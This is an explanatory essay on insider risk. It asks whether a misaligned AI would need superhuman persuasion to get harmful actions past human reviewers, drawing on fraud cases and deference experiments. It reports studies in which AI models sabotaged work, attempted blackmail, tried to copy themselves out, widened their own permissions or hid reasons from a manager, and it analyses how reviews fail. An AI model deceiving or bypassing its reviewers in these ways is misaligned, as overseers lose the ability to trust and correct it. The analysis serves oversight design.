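# How insiders win over their reviewers, and whether an AI would need superhuman persuasion to do the same

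## State what the claim assumes about reviewers

Insider risk is the danger that someone an organisation trusts with access to its money, systems or secrets will use that access to do harm. Security specialists have dealt with it in human employees for decades, and more recently a few of them, along with some AI safety researchers, have applied the idea to AI systems with accounts and permissions inside organisations. Some arguments for AI risk now replace the dishonest employee with an AI system that tries to get a harmful action past the people who check its work. These arguments have to assume something about the reviewers. They may assume that an AI could talk almost any reviewer into almost anything, or only that reviewers sometimes miss things, and these assumptions need very different evidence.

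An insider is a person or system that an organisation has trusted with access and that can misuse it. A reviewer is someone whose job is to approve, audit or investigate what an insider does. For example, when a clerk in the accounts department prepares a wire transfer to a supplier, the bank holds the money until a manager also approves it. The clerk is the insider and the manager is the reviewer. Similarly, at a software company, one engineer writes a change to a program and a colleague reads it before it reaches customers. An AI agent that prepared the payment or wrote the code would be the insider, and the manager or colleague would still be the reviewer.

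Official definitions of an insider differ on whether the word implies wrongdoing. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, whether honest, careless or malicious. The *insider* entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a similar definition and a narrower one, an entity that uses its authorised access in ways the people who granted it did not approve. The broad sense suits a discussion of reviewers better, because a reviewer has to decide on a request before anyone knows whether the trust was misplaced.

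Social engineering means getting a person to grant or overlook something by exploiting their trust rather than a technical flaw. In one of the definitions in NIST's *social engineering* entry, the deceiver associates with the victim "to gain confidence and trust". Its ordinary tactics are building rapport, giving suspicious actions a plausible explanation, and exploiting deference, the habit of accepting a claim because of the speaker's standing or expertise. Superhuman persuasion, by contrast, would mean changing people's beliefs or decisions more reliably than the best human persuaders could in the same conditions.

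A misaligned AI is an AI system that acts towards goals its developers or users did not intend. The term does not imply malice or consciousness.

### AI systems as insiders

The idea that an insider need not be human predates today's AI systems. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an insider as a user, "usually a person", who works from inside a system's security perimeter. The word "usually" allows for software, although Shirey's example is a salesclerk with access to the cash register.

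Paul Martin, a former head of the British government's authority on personnel security, and Sarah Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, argued directly that AI systems can pose an insider risk. Martin had outlined the argument in a 2024 book. In January 2025 they published a short commentary, *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, with RUSI, a London defence think tank. They defined an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and observed that the definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". They complained that security practitioners were mostly not thinking about AI, and that AI experts were mostly not thinking about insiders.

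In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) worked out the substitution in detail that spring. They took six characteristics on which human insiders vary (intention, outside influence, covertness, timing, access and competence) and argued that all six make sense for AI systems too. The paper is more guarded about intention than their January commentary, in which they reported that some models were already capable of scheming. In the paper they hold that language models have no deceitful intent, and that three of the four known cases they list can be explained without any intention to deceive. Whether a model intends to deceive matters less to a reviewer than one might expect, because a manager who receives a false account of a trade is misinformed either way.

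Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also took up the label, putting "insider threats" in the title of its 2025 report on simulations in which models sometimes resorted to blackmail. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces the text of that report. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) introduced the term "agentic insider threat" for a misaligned agent that has no outside adversary behind it, passes every evaluation, and goes wrong only in deployment. This definition is stricter than necessary for an argument about reviewers, which would apply equally to an agent that a company deployed even though it had failed some of its tests.

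The boldest version of the claim came in June 2026 from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum to the US government, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) call the potential insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human staff pose. They reduce insider risk to two elements, authorised access and an action that can damage national security. For access, they cite AI models on the Department of War's classified networks and a military AI platform with more than 1.3 million users. For damaging action, they cite research in which models sabotaged work, attempted blackmail, tried to copy themselves to outside systems, or covertly widened their own permissions.

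This case does not depend on persuasive skill. A model that was hopeless at conversation could satisfy both elements. The memorandum includes human insiders such as Robert Hanssen at the FBI and Edward Snowden at the National Security Agency because of what they had access to, and its argument does not depend on how they got on with colleagues. It does include lying to overseers, but as a way for a model to avoid timely detection. Blackmail works by threat rather than by winning someone's confidence.

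"Functionally indistinguishable" is also a narrower claim than it sounds. It covers the kinds of harm that access makes possible, such as leaks, sabotage and theft, but not whether a model is as likely as an employee to cause them. Pistillo and colleagues caution that models may not behave in deployment as they do in adversarial tests. Yet they conclude that AI models have become functionally indistinguishable from human *personnel*, which is much more than the two elements can support.

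Security practice so far only partly treats AI systems as insiders. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports a survey by the security vendor Trellix, in which 78% of 600 chief information security officers included AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk. At 95% of the companies, an AI agent or other autonomous system had some link to an insider incident in the past year, but that figure includes any link, however trivial the incident. CISA revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026, but according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the new AI material covers people who use AI to deceive employees, not AI systems as insiders in their own right.

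### The argument and its weak point

None of these works sets out the full argument about reviewers in one place. Put together, it has five premises:

1. An AI system has access to something valuable, such as money, code or confidential data.
2. It pursues a goal that its developers or users did not intend, and a harmful action would serve that goal.
3. A human reviewer must approve the action, or could notice it in time to stop it.
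4. The reviewer lets it through.
5. Serious harm follows.

The evidence for these premises is uneven. Hardly anyone disputes that AI systems have access. The evidence that they pursue unintended goals comes mostly from laboratory work, and Apollo's caution about that work applies here. The claim also assumes serious harm, which doesn't follow from the other premises, since much of what gets past a reviewer does little damage.

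The claim assumes that a human reviewer stands in the way, which is sometimes false. As Help Net Security points out, an agent can run tasks on credentials that a person has delegated to it and make decisions that no human individually approved. It can then do harm without winning anyone over. This may well be the more pressing danger, but it has no bearing on how persuasive an AI would need to be. A reviewer who looks only after the event may also be too late to prevent any harm, even if they notice everything. Security chiefs in the Trellix survey said that detecting an insider incident takes about seven hours and responding takes another eight.

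What remains is the premise that the reviewer lets the action through, and it has two readings.

On the strong reading, almost any reviewer can be talked into almost anything, however carefully she works. A review's pass rate, the share of harmful actions it lets through, would then be near 100%. Organisations do refuse and catch human insiders, so an AI would need superhuman persuasion to achieve that rate.

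The weak reading assumes only that some reviewers, in ordinary working conditions, let some harmful actions through. It assumes nothing about how well the AI argues, or whether it argues at all.

Writers on security tend to describe human weakness in universal terms, which makes it easy to confuse the weak reading with the strong one. In their commentary for RUSI, Martin and Mercer write that we are all susceptible to social engineering; in the later paper they soften this to "potentially" and "to varying extents". Even if they are right, and every reviewer has some bad day on which some story would get past her, that supports only the weak reading. It does not follow that a single system could get any story past every reviewer on any day.

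Critics object that the argument assumes reviewers are gullible. They point out that reviewers are trained, have heard excuses before, and have their own jobs at stake. In the critics' view, no one who has worked in an accounts department would cause a catastrophe by signing away the company because a machine worded the request nicely.

This complaint is fair against the strong reading. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay the Berkman Klein Center (2025) presents as a case for AI as a "normal" technology like electricity, take a similar view. A commenter on AI Snake Oil quotes their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. That prediction, if correct, would seriously weaken the strong reading. But the strong reading would not follow even if the prediction failed, because a system could beat the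 best human persuaders and still be far from winning over nearly everyone.

The weak reading withstands both the complaint and the forecast. A manager who approves a fraudulent transfer usually thinks she is doing her job, not acting against her own interest, and refusing would mean an awkward conversation and half an hour's work. The weak reading doesn't insult her either. According to IEEE's *Social Engineering (security)*, an overview from the engineers' professional association, susceptibility is not simply a matter of intelligence or education. It also depends on conditions that the employer shapes, such as workload, the clarity of people's roles and the culture around reporting. The overview recommends that more than one person authorise a wire transfer, to limit the damage once an attacker has deceived one employee. A company that adopts this rule assumes only that competent people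 will sometimes be wrong.

But the weak reading, that some harmful actions get through, leaves open which ones. A reviewer may approve small irregularities all year and still stop the transfer that would ruin the firm, whereas the premise about serious harm requires that the ruinous transfer get through. People who defend the argument on the weak reading therefore need to explain why the actions that get through would include the seriously harmful ones, and they do not always do so. Assuming an AI that can talk its way past any scrutiny would bring back the strong reading, along with the objection to it.

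### Three ways a review fails

"The reviewer lets it through" can describe three different events. Suppose the clerk secretly controls a bank account and wants the manager to approve a transfer to it.

He may persuade her to change her decision even though she has the relevant facts. She knows that nobody has confirmed the new account and that the rules require a phone call to the supplier, but he talks her into skipping the call just this once. Martin and Mercer imagine an AI doing something similar when it asks a systems manager for wider access, saying that it cannot perform its tasks otherwise.

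The insider may instead deceive the reviewer about the facts. He attaches a forged letter in which the supplier announces its new account, and she reads it carefully, reasons correctly from it and reaches the wrong answer. Martin and Mercer list a known case in which a language model acted on an insider tip about a lucrative trade, then consistently hid the real reason in its reports to its manager. Even a stubborn manager can approve such a trade, because the report omits the fact that would have stopped him.

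The manager may also never really check, because she has forty transfers to approve before lunch and this clerk's have always been in order. Martin and Mercer see the same danger in a model that is right most of the time, because users come to over-trust it and can miss one very damaging lie.

Persuasion, deception and failure to review are hard to tell apart in real cases. Suppose an AI tells the systems manager that it needs wider access to do its work. It is persuading him if that is true and deceiving him if it is false. If he grants such requests by habit, he has not reviewed anything. It helps to ask what the reviewer knew when she approved. If she knew what mattered, someone persuaded her. If she checked but the information she found was false, someone deceived her. If she could have found the truth but did not look, she approved without reviewing.

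These three failures require very different things of the insider. Persuading an informed reviewer takes skill with people, and it is the only one of the three that superhuman persuasion would directly help with. Deceiving her takes some control over what she sees. Getting an unchecked approval may take only a good record and a busy reviewer. An experiment that measures how far an AI can shift people's opinions therefore bears mainly on persuasion. If the AI does poorly, that should give little reassurance to a company whose managers approve whatever the system sends them.

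## Look at what human insiders did to the people who checked them

A trader, a fund manager, an intelligence analyst and a contributor to a free software project each got past the people checking them for years. Investigators and colleagues later worked out, in varying detail, what the reviewers had seen, what the insiders had told them and why the reviewers accepted it. If getting past a reviewer normally took extraordinary persuasion, we would expect to find it in these cases.

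### Seventy-four alerts at Société Générale

Jérôme Kerviel was a trader at the French bank Société Générale. He dealt in turbo warrants, which let clients make leveraged bets on share prices, and his job included hedging the bank's side of those bets so that it ran little risk. From 2005 he also placed large bets of his own with the bank's money. By January 2008 they had reached €49 billion, and closing them left the bank with a loss of €4.9 billion. To hide the bets, he entered fictitious trades that appeared to cancel them out, then withdrew each one before anyone was due to confirm it.

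In *Mission Green* (2008), Société Générale's internal inspectors counted 74 email exchanges in which the bank's control staff had found an anomaly in Jérôme Kerviel's trades. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other ten. The anomalies included a trade that matured on a Saturday and another, with a nominal value of €7 billion, that had a placeholder instead of the other party's name. In June 2007, the earnings in his books differed from those in a subsidiary's books by more than €1 billion.

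When an alert came up, staff usually asked Kerviel about it. He would give them a reason, often a booking error, and then change or cancel the trade so that the anomaly disappeared. The inspectors repeatedly found that staff had followed the procedures but had taken no initiative to verify what he told them. Under the procedures, their job was done once two sets of figures agreed. They often did not tell their superiors, even when the sums were enormous, because the procedures did not require it. Kerviel hardly persuaded these people, since most of them never examined his claims.

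The last two weeks of the fraud show that Kerviel's explanations could work even when the person checking him didn't understand them. On 7 January 2008 the bank's risk department found a very high exposure to a single outside broker, which came from eight of his fictitious trades. A member of the support team asked him about them the next day. He replied in trading jargon that the trades reflected money he owed the broker and that he would rebook them. She later admitted to the inspectors that she had not understood his answer. He cancelled the trades on 9 January, a colleague of hers confirmed that the problem was over, and the risk department closed the matter.

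The matter came up again because another department was working from older data. The accountants who calculated how much capital the bank had to hold against its risks had received their figures on 8 January, before the cancellation. On 15 January, the same eight trades pushed their result far above what they expected. They asked the support team and learned that Kerviel had cancelled the trades. He then told the accountants, falsely, that a colleague in accounting had approved how he had recorded them. One accountant telephoned him several times and could not make sense of his answers either. But she and her colleagues still had to explain their result and could not, so they called a meeting.

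At the meeting Kerviel changed his story and named a different bank as the other party to the trades, which made the capital problem much smaller. The accountants asked him for a signed contract. The next day he emailed a forged confirmation, one of seven forged emails the inspectors identified. That evening a manager took charge and proposed calling his own contact at the other bank on Saturday. The call showed that the trades did not exist.

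A phone call would not have settled most of the earlier alerts, because Kerviel had booked many of his fictitious trades against placeholders or a subsidiary, which left no outsider to call. Other checks would probably have worked, but the inspectors point out that nobody at the time monitored cancelled trades, trades with distant start dates or unusually large positions. Asking a second person inside the bank did not guarantee an independent answer. When control staff questioned Kerviel's trading assistant about a discrepancy in July 2007, the assistant asked Kerviel and passed on his answer unchanged. The assistant had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades, and the inspectors suspected collusion but left the question to the courts.

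Kerviel's managers did no better than the control staff. His immediate superior left in January 2007, and nobody replaced him for two and a half months. In March, Kerviel himself signed off the earnings of his main account. The new manager had no specific knowledge of trading and told the inspectors that he trusted his traders to answer questions. In a November letter to the bank, the derivatives exchange Eurex mentioned purchases of nearly €1.2 billion of futures in two hours. The compliance department passed Kerviel's explanation to his manager, who did not react. A more senior manager repeatedly raised Kerviel's reluctance to take holidays, which banks treat as a warning sign because a fraud often needs daily attention. Kerviel spoke of his father's death, and the manager accepted that explanation.

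This is the bank's own account, and the bank had reasons to portray its managers as careless rather than complicit. Kerviel has long maintained that his superiors knew what he was doing. The inspectors found that his superiors did not know about the hidden positions, though his desk had tolerated smaller unauthorised bets. If Kerviel is right, the managers tolerated his trading and were not deceived. The control staff would still be an example of deception, and their emails are better evidence anyway. PricewaterhouseCoopers, which reviewed the affair separately, put part of the blame on staffing. It found that the bank had not given its control functions the resources to match the growth in trading, according to Risk.net's *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*.

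### Madoff and the third-party records

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme in New York for decades, using some clients' deposits to pay others who withdrew money. He counts as an insider here because thousands of people trusted him with their money. The reviewers were examiners from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, who missed the fraud. FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, admits that its examinations missed it too. It estimates investors' losses at $64 billion, including profits Madoff had invented.

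SEC examiners saw largely what Bernard Madoff showed them. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*, published in August 2009, describes a 1992 inquiry into Avellino & Bienes, a firm that had been raising money for him. The examiners wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which holds shares on behalf of brokers and so can show what each broker has. According to the report, they asked Madoff for these records instead of requesting them from the company. They also did not look into where he had found the money to repay Avellino & Bienes's investors.

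Independent verification is evidence that the insider neither supplies nor controls. A document sent directly by DTC would have qualified, but one that came through Madoff was only another statement by Madoff, however official it looked.

The examiners had some reason to believe Madoff. *The Madoff Case*, an unsigned online history of the fraud, recounts that he had built one of the largest firms of its kind in the country, chaired the NASDAQ stock market and sat on SEC advisory committees. The inspector general noted that the 1992 team was relatively inexperienced and knew of his stature. According to Talking Points Memo's summary of the inspector general's findings, Madoff used his air of authority to confuse and intimidate examiners who were out of their depth. This is a fairly pure case of deference, because an examiner a few years into the job had to decide whether a former chairman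 of NASDAQ was lying when he said he had bought shares.

The SEC also had tips, so inexperience and awe cannot be the whole explanation. Over the years it received six substantive complaints that raised serious red flags, and one informant alleged that Madoff kept two sets of records. Insurance Journal (2009) reported that the inspector general, David Kotz, said SEC staff had at times resisted whistle-blowers' efforts to expose Madoff. Kotz found no evidence that improper ties to Madoff or his family had influenced the staff's work, so corruption does not explain the failure.

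A second review, published by the SEC (2009) that September, looked more closely at the examiners' methods and found that they had left numerous contradictions unresolved. The examiners did not understand how Madoff's firm executed and settled its supposed trades, and never obtained independent trading data to compare with his clients' statements. An examiner who does not know how a trade settles will not know whom to ask about it, so even a weak false explanation can pass, much as Kerviel's did with the support team.

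The decisive check was not difficult. *The Madoff Case* quotes the inspector general's conclusion that checking the trades with a third party such as DTC would have exposed the scheme in 2006. The inspector general, Kotz (2009), told the Senate that his own office got records from DTC, the clearing house and FINRA simply by requesting them. His staff knew what they were looking for, but an examiner can ask a depository whether the shares are there without suspecting a Ponzi scheme.

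No examiner exposed Madoff. He admitted the fraud in December 2008, after the financial crisis led clients to ask for more money than he had.

### A security interview at the Defense Intelligence Agency

Ana Montes was an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, and became one of the government's leading experts on Cuba. She spied for Cuba from the time she joined in 1985. In 1996 a colleague voiced suspicions about her, and a DIA security officer interviewed her. She had answers to his questions, and with only the colleague's suspicions and no evidence of espionage, he let the matter drop.

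Four years later the same officer learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent inside the government. The little the FBI knew about this person fitted Montes, including a trip to the US base at Guantánamo Bay that appeared in travel records. The FBI put her under surveillance, secretly searched her flat, copied her computer's hard drive and arrested her in September 2001. A search like that could have settled the question in 1996, but nobody would have authorised one based only on a colleague's misgivings.

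The Defense Department inspector general's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) covers the handling of the case. The government released the review only with deletions, and the interview left no record comparable to Kerviel's emails, so the case is weaker evidence than his. It does add an example of a reviewer whose whole task was to judge whether the person in front of him was loyal. Montes was prepared for that kind of judgement because the Cubans had trained her to defeat lie detectors before she joined the agency.

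### The volunteer who maintained xz Utils

xz Utils is a free program for compressing data that runs on most Linux systems, including a large share of the world's servers. For years Lasse Collin looked after it alone and unpaid. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it. In early 2024 Tan added a backdoor, a hidden way in that would have let an attacker run commands on affected servers. Nobody has publicly established who Tan was, or whether Tan was one person.

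Collin was the reviewer because Tan's changes needed his approval, and he saw a helpful contributor and a growing number of complaints. According to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Collin had already accepted four of Tan's patches by May 2022. That month, someone called Dennis Ens asked whether one version of the program still had a maintainer. Collin apologised for being slow. He wrote that his resources were "too limited", and that Tan had been helping him in private and might take on a bigger role. Within three weeks another correspondent, Jigar Kumar, told the mailing list that nothing would progress until the project had a new maintainer.

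Neither correspondent seems to have been an ordinary user. Schneier's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) quotes a reconstruction by the technology site Ars Technica, according to which Kumar, Ens and several others who pressed Collin had never appeared on the list before. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* says the accounts are widely thought to be sock puppets, false identities created for the purpose and then abandoned. It adds that such impatience is common in free software, which helps explain why the pressure did not look like an attack.

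Collin was persuaded that the project needed more help, and it did. He was overworked, and Tan did good work. But Tan probably also controlled some of the people who made Collin feel he needed help, which Collin did not know. Judged by what he knew when he decided, Collin was deceived, mostly with accurate statements. Tan eventually became co-maintainer and, as The Intercept (2024) reports, could then add code without anyone's approval.

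People could have checked the code both before and after Tan's promotion. Ars Technica also found that in 2021 the same account had changed another project, libarchive, replacing a function with one long known to be less secure, and that nobody noticed at the time. In xz itself, part of the malicious code was in the packages Tan released but not in the public source code. Anyone who compared the two would have found a difference, though they might well have ignored it because release packages routinely contain extra files. Reading those files would have shown what the code did, which corresponding with Tan could not.

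According to bad.technology's *XZ Utils Backdoor*, the Microsoft engineer Andres Freund found the backdoor by accident while investigating a delay of about half a second in logging in to a server. He was not reviewing Tan's work and had formed no view of Tan's character. By then the backdoor had reached only a few test versions of Linux, so the worst of the harm never happened.

### Rapport, deference and plausible explanation

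All three ordinary tactics appear in these cases, in different proportions. Rapport mattered most in xz Utils, where two years of useful work and private help earned Tan a position that no stranger would have received. It played a smaller part at Société Générale, where Kerviel had an extensive network of contacts and a senior manager who asked about his holidays sympathized with him about his father. Kerviel and Tan needed only to be competent and pleasant to deal with, as most honest colleagues are, and did not have to charm anyone.

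Reviewers deferred most to Madoff, but an insider doesn't need a famous name to receive deference. Kerviel held no high rank, yet the support team deferred to his expertise because he was the trader and they assumed his answer made sense to traders. An examiner who doesn't understand settlement is in much the same position as that team. In both cases the reviewer's ignorance helped the insider, because people who feel they ought to understand an explanation may hesitate to admit that they don't.

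All four insiders relied on plausible explanations, but Kerviel's were surprisingly poor. Several of the people who received them could not follow them. Others got answers that did not fit the question or that contradicted what he had said before. His explanations worked because he gave them promptly, along with a correction that removed the anomaly. Experiments would be needed to establish whether people generally accept poor reasons as readily as good ones, since one bank's experience cannot show this.

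Some of what the insiders did fits none of these tactics. Kerviel and Madoff supplied false records, and Kerviel varied his methods so that he would seldom have to deal with the same member of staff twice. Working conditions also helped the insiders. One desk had no manager for ten weeks, the SEC sent an inexperienced team, and Collin was doing alone a job that a company would have given to several people. The same tactics might have failed under better conditions.

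All four of these people had only human powers of persuasion, so an insider can get past at least some trained reviewers without superhuman ones. Madoff, at least, may have been exceptionally persuasive for a human, and that certainly helped him with investors, but it isn't needed to explain why the examiners failed to write to DTC.

This supports the weak reading of the claim about AI insiders, and it helps explain how a ruinous action can get through, not only small irregularities. In July 2005 Kerviel's manager caught him with an unauthorised position of about €10 million and reprimanded him, but missed the fictitious trades that were hiding it. Over the next two and a half years the hidden bets grew several thousandfold. The questions people received were about a missing counterparty or a mismatch between two ledgers, each of which looked like clerical work, and never about whether to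 approve a €49 billion bet. The size of the bets finally helped expose him, through the capital calculation, but by then most of the damage was unavoidable.

### How insiders come to light

None of the four cases ended because a reviewer correctly judged the insider to be dishonest. A capital calculation and a phone call exposed Kerviel, and a slow login exposed Tan. Investigators identified Montes by matching intelligence about an unknown agent against records, and Madoff confessed.

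Judging people can still be useful. The colleague who distrusted Montes in 1996 was right, and the officer had reason to think of her in 2000 because he had interviewed her once before. Suspicion was a good reason to look for evidence, but it failed when the only way to follow it up was another conversation with the suspect.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, collected a much larger set of cases for *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026). Its members described 2,402 frauds by employees, managers and owners that they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips brought 43% of the frauds to light. Internal audit, the next most common method, found 15%, and management review, the closest of these categories to a manager checking a clerk's transfers, found 13%. More than half of the tips came from employees, and about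 a third came from customers, suppliers and other outsiders.

The typical fraud ran for a year before anyone detected it, but this varied with the method of detection. Surveillance or monitoring typically caught frauds after six months, account reconciliation after eight, tips after twelve, and notification by the police after twenty-four. Some of this variation may reflect the kind of fraud each method is good at finding. Account reconciliation, for example, works better against crude theft of cash than against bribery.

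These figures only partly fit the four cases. They support the idea that measurement and records work quickly. But fraud is most often detected through a tip, and ACFE's categories do not record what the person who gave it had noticed. A tip could come from a warehouse worker who saw a van leaving at night or from one who simply distrusts her boss.

ACFE also reports that 84% of fraudsters displayed at least one behavioural red flag, but investigators looked for the red flags in people they already knew to be guilty. Without the figure for honest employees, the 84% cannot show that red flags pick out fraudsters, so it is not a good argument for judging character. In an invented example, 10 of a company's 1,000 employees are committing fraud, and a fifth of the honest ones also show some warning sign, such as money trouble. About 8 fraudsters and 198 honest people would then have a red flag,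 and a manager who accused everyone with one would be right about 4% of the time. Checking people's pasts does not work much better. ASIS (2026), the security professionals' association, highlights ACFE's finding that 88% of fraudsters had passed their pre-employment background checks without a red flag.

### Attempts that leave no record

All of this evidence comes from famous insiders, so it leaves out most of the reviewers who did their jobs. Investigators wrote about Kerviel because he succeeded for years and then failed spectacularly. If a clerk at another bank tried something similar and a colleague rang the supposed counterparty on the first morning, the bank may have quietly dismissed him or treated it as a mistake, and nobody would have written such a long report about him.

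It also leaves out the insiders whom nobody has caught. Their absence makes reviewers look better than they are, while the missing refusals make them look worse, and we can't tell from the cases which gap is larger. ACFE's 2,402 frauds have the same problem on a larger scale, because they include only frauds that somebody discovered and that a certified examiner then investigated and chose to report. ACFE itself cautions that its data do not represent all such frauds. The 13% for management review is a share of detected frauds, not the chance that a manager will detect one.

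Even the count of alerts at Société Générale is a poor measure of how good the reviewers were. Thirty-eight alerts directly linked to the fraud failed to expose it before the thirty-ninth did, a pass rate of 97%. But any fraud exposed at the thirty-ninth alert must have survived the first thirty-eight, however good the reviewers were. If each alert had an independent one-in-ten chance of exposing the trader, he would have survived all thirty-eight with a probability of 0.9^38, or just under 2%. That would be remarkable luck for a trader picked at random, but much less remarkable for the one who became famous out of all the dishonest traders in the world's banks.

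The alerts were not independent. For most of them, the control staff asked Kerviel for an explanation and looked no further, so whatever let the first one pass was likely to let the next one pass too. That makes the control staff at this bank look weak even after allowing for luck, but it is little evidence about other banks.

The four cases show that ordinary tactics can be enough, but not how often they work. To find out, researchers would need to know how many harmful requests reviewers received, including those they turned down, and the surest way to know that is to plant the requests themselves.

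## Measure how often ordinary tactics and ordinary conditions defeat a review

Planting the requests also lets researchers change one condition at a time, such as who makes the request or whether the reviewer will have to explain her decision. But the studies usually lose some realism, because many participants are students and most of the professionals know that a wrong answer won't hurt anyone.

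### Rapport and status

Auditors check a company's accounts but depend on its staff for documents and explanations. Junior auditors in their early twenties collect much of this evidence by questioning people who are older and know far more about the business.

In *The Effect of the Social Mismatch between Staff Auditors and Client Management*, Bennett and Hatfield (2013) tested whether juniors collect less evidence because of this gap. Their participants were graduate students who had worked full-time in public accounting for at least one busy season. Each played a junior auditor who had to resolve differences between a company's records and what its customers reported. An accountant playing the company's controller, who runs its accounting, had information that might help, and each participant decided whether to go and ask for it.

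When the controller was close to the participants in age and experience, 83% went to ask, but only 35% did when the controller was older and more experienced, according to IFAC's *Research Insights*, a summary from the international accountants' federation. In a third version, the senior controller also tried to undermine the participants' confidence, for example by remarking that a question was very simple, but this made no difference. Seniority alone kept most of the juniors away, so a controller with something to hide would not have needed to charm or frighten them.

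About half of the participants who had not collected all the evidence wrote up their findings vaguely or inappropriately, so a more senior auditor checking their work would probably have overlooked the gap. Email helped, with 69% of participants asking for more evidence when they could do so in writing. But when Annisya and Kiswara (2014) repeated the study with 90 Indonesian audit staff in *Efek Ketidak Cocokan Sosial antara Staf Audit dan Manajemen Klien*, they found no statistically significant preference for email.

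Bennett and Hatfield studied students and counted the questions they asked, but did not measure how many frauds they missed. Working auditors describe the same unease. Insight Magazine reports interviews with staff auditors at large and regional firms, most of whom felt inexperienced and unprepared beside their clients. Gimbar, one of the interviewers, points out that the client's management also pays the auditor. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat tested this separate source of pressure by changing who paid.

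*Interpersonal Affect, Accountability and Experience in Auditor Fraud Risk Judgments* describes an experiment on whether auditors go easier on a client they like. 140 working auditors, from juniors to partners, watched a video of a colleague interviewing a company's finance chief. In one version the finance chief was pleasant and interested when they met, and in the other he was rude and abrasive. The rest of the interview was identical and contained signs of a moderate risk of fraud. The auditors then rated the likelihood of fraud from 1 to 11, with the midpoint representing an average client.

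Auditors who had never assessed fraud risk at work rated the risk at 8.3 for the rude man and 7.2 for the pleasant man. Warning them that they would have to explain their rating did not narrow the gap. Auditors who had assessed fraud risk before showed a similar gap, 8.2 against 7.2, but when they knew they would have to explain themselves, they rated both men 8.1. *Client Likeability in Auditor Fraud Risk Judgments* (2018) reports that a prompt to "consider the opposite" reduced the bias among the inexperienced auditors.

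Likeability therefore made a difference of about one point on an eleven-point scale. Auditors still rated even the pleasant man as riskier than an average client. The experiment had no neutral version, so it can't show whether pleasantness lowered suspicion or rudeness raised it, and only the first would help an insider. Each group had only 13 to 21 auditors, so the finding about experience and explanations is tentative.

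Researchers have also found mixed results from deliberate attempts to win auditors over. Messier, Robertson and Simon (2015), in *The effects of client management concession*, found that when a manager gave way on one correction to the accounts, less experienced auditors trusted him more and proposed smaller corrections overall. Ingratiation added only a little to that trust. But the auditors were no more likely to propose corrections small enough for the company to meet analysts' profit forecasts, the result a manager would most want.

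Robertson (2010), in *The Effects of Ingratiation and Client Incentive on Auditor Judgment*, found that auditors complied more readily with an ingratiating client who had little reason to influence them than with one who had a strong reason. The auditors seem to have considered what the client stood to gain, so a clerk with no apparent motive would persuade them more easily than a finance chief with a bonus at stake.

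### Deference

Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes a famous experiment on professional deference, in which Charles Hofling and his colleagues tested 22 hospital nurses on night duty. A researcher posing as "Dr Smith", whom none of the nurses had met, telephoned each one and told her to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten. The label gave a daily maximum of 10 mg, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules did not allow telephone orders. Dr Smith said he was in a hurry and would sign the form when he arrived.

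Twenty-one of the 22 nurses started to obey before a hidden observer stopped them. The drug was an inert pill, so no patient was in danger. These were working nurses who did not know they were being studied, which makes the result unusually realistic.

In interviews afterwards, about half of the nurses who complied said they had not noticed that the dose was too high. The rest said they had noticed but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. Deference in the strict sense therefore explains only about half of the failures, and the other half look more like the manager who approves a transfer without reading it. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed when nurses refused, so the nurses were breaking a rule that doctors routinely ignored.

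Rank and Jacobson ran a similar test in 1977 and got almost the opposite result. They telephoned 18 hospital nurses and ordered an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew. The caller used the name of a real physician at the hospital, and the nurses could consult colleagues. Only two nurses prepared to give the dose.

Both samples are tiny. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of compliance runs from about 77% to nearly 100% in Hofling's conditions, and from about 1% to 35% in Rank and Jacobson's. These ranges do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But Rank and Jacobson changed the caller, the drug and the access to colleagues all at once, so their result doesn't show which change mattered. The caller's familiar name should, if anything, have made the order easier to accept, so the more likely reasons for refusing are knowing the drug and being able to talk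 to colleagues.

Hofling's team also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital and asked what they would do. Thirty-one said they would refuse. This result is relevant to the objection that no trained reviewer would fall for an ordinary request, because people who raise it are usually imagining the request, as these 33 were. The comparison is loose, however, because most of the 33 were students and none was on the phone with an impatient doctor.

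Later experiments fall between the two extremes. In a 2020 simulation by Delaloye and colleagues, an actor playing a senior physician gave an incorrect drug order to 48 teams of hospital staff treating a simulated child in an emergency. Exactly half the teams followed it. Simply Psychology rates this as the most trustworthy evidence on following a senior's orders because it measured what professionals at several sites did, although the patient was not real.

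None of these studies shows what the same people would have done without the bad advice. *Herding-like behaviour in medical decision making* (Stoffel, Spencer and colleagues, 2024) supplies that comparison with 475 general practitioners in England. Each doctor read about two patients, a 70-year-old who could not sleep and a 27-year-old with a ten-day cough. Clinical guidelines called for no medication in either case. The study randomly assigned doctors to see a specialist's recommendation to prescribe, the same recommendation from a fellow GP, or no recommendation.

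| Recommendation to prescribe | Prescribed sleeping tablets | Prescribed antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
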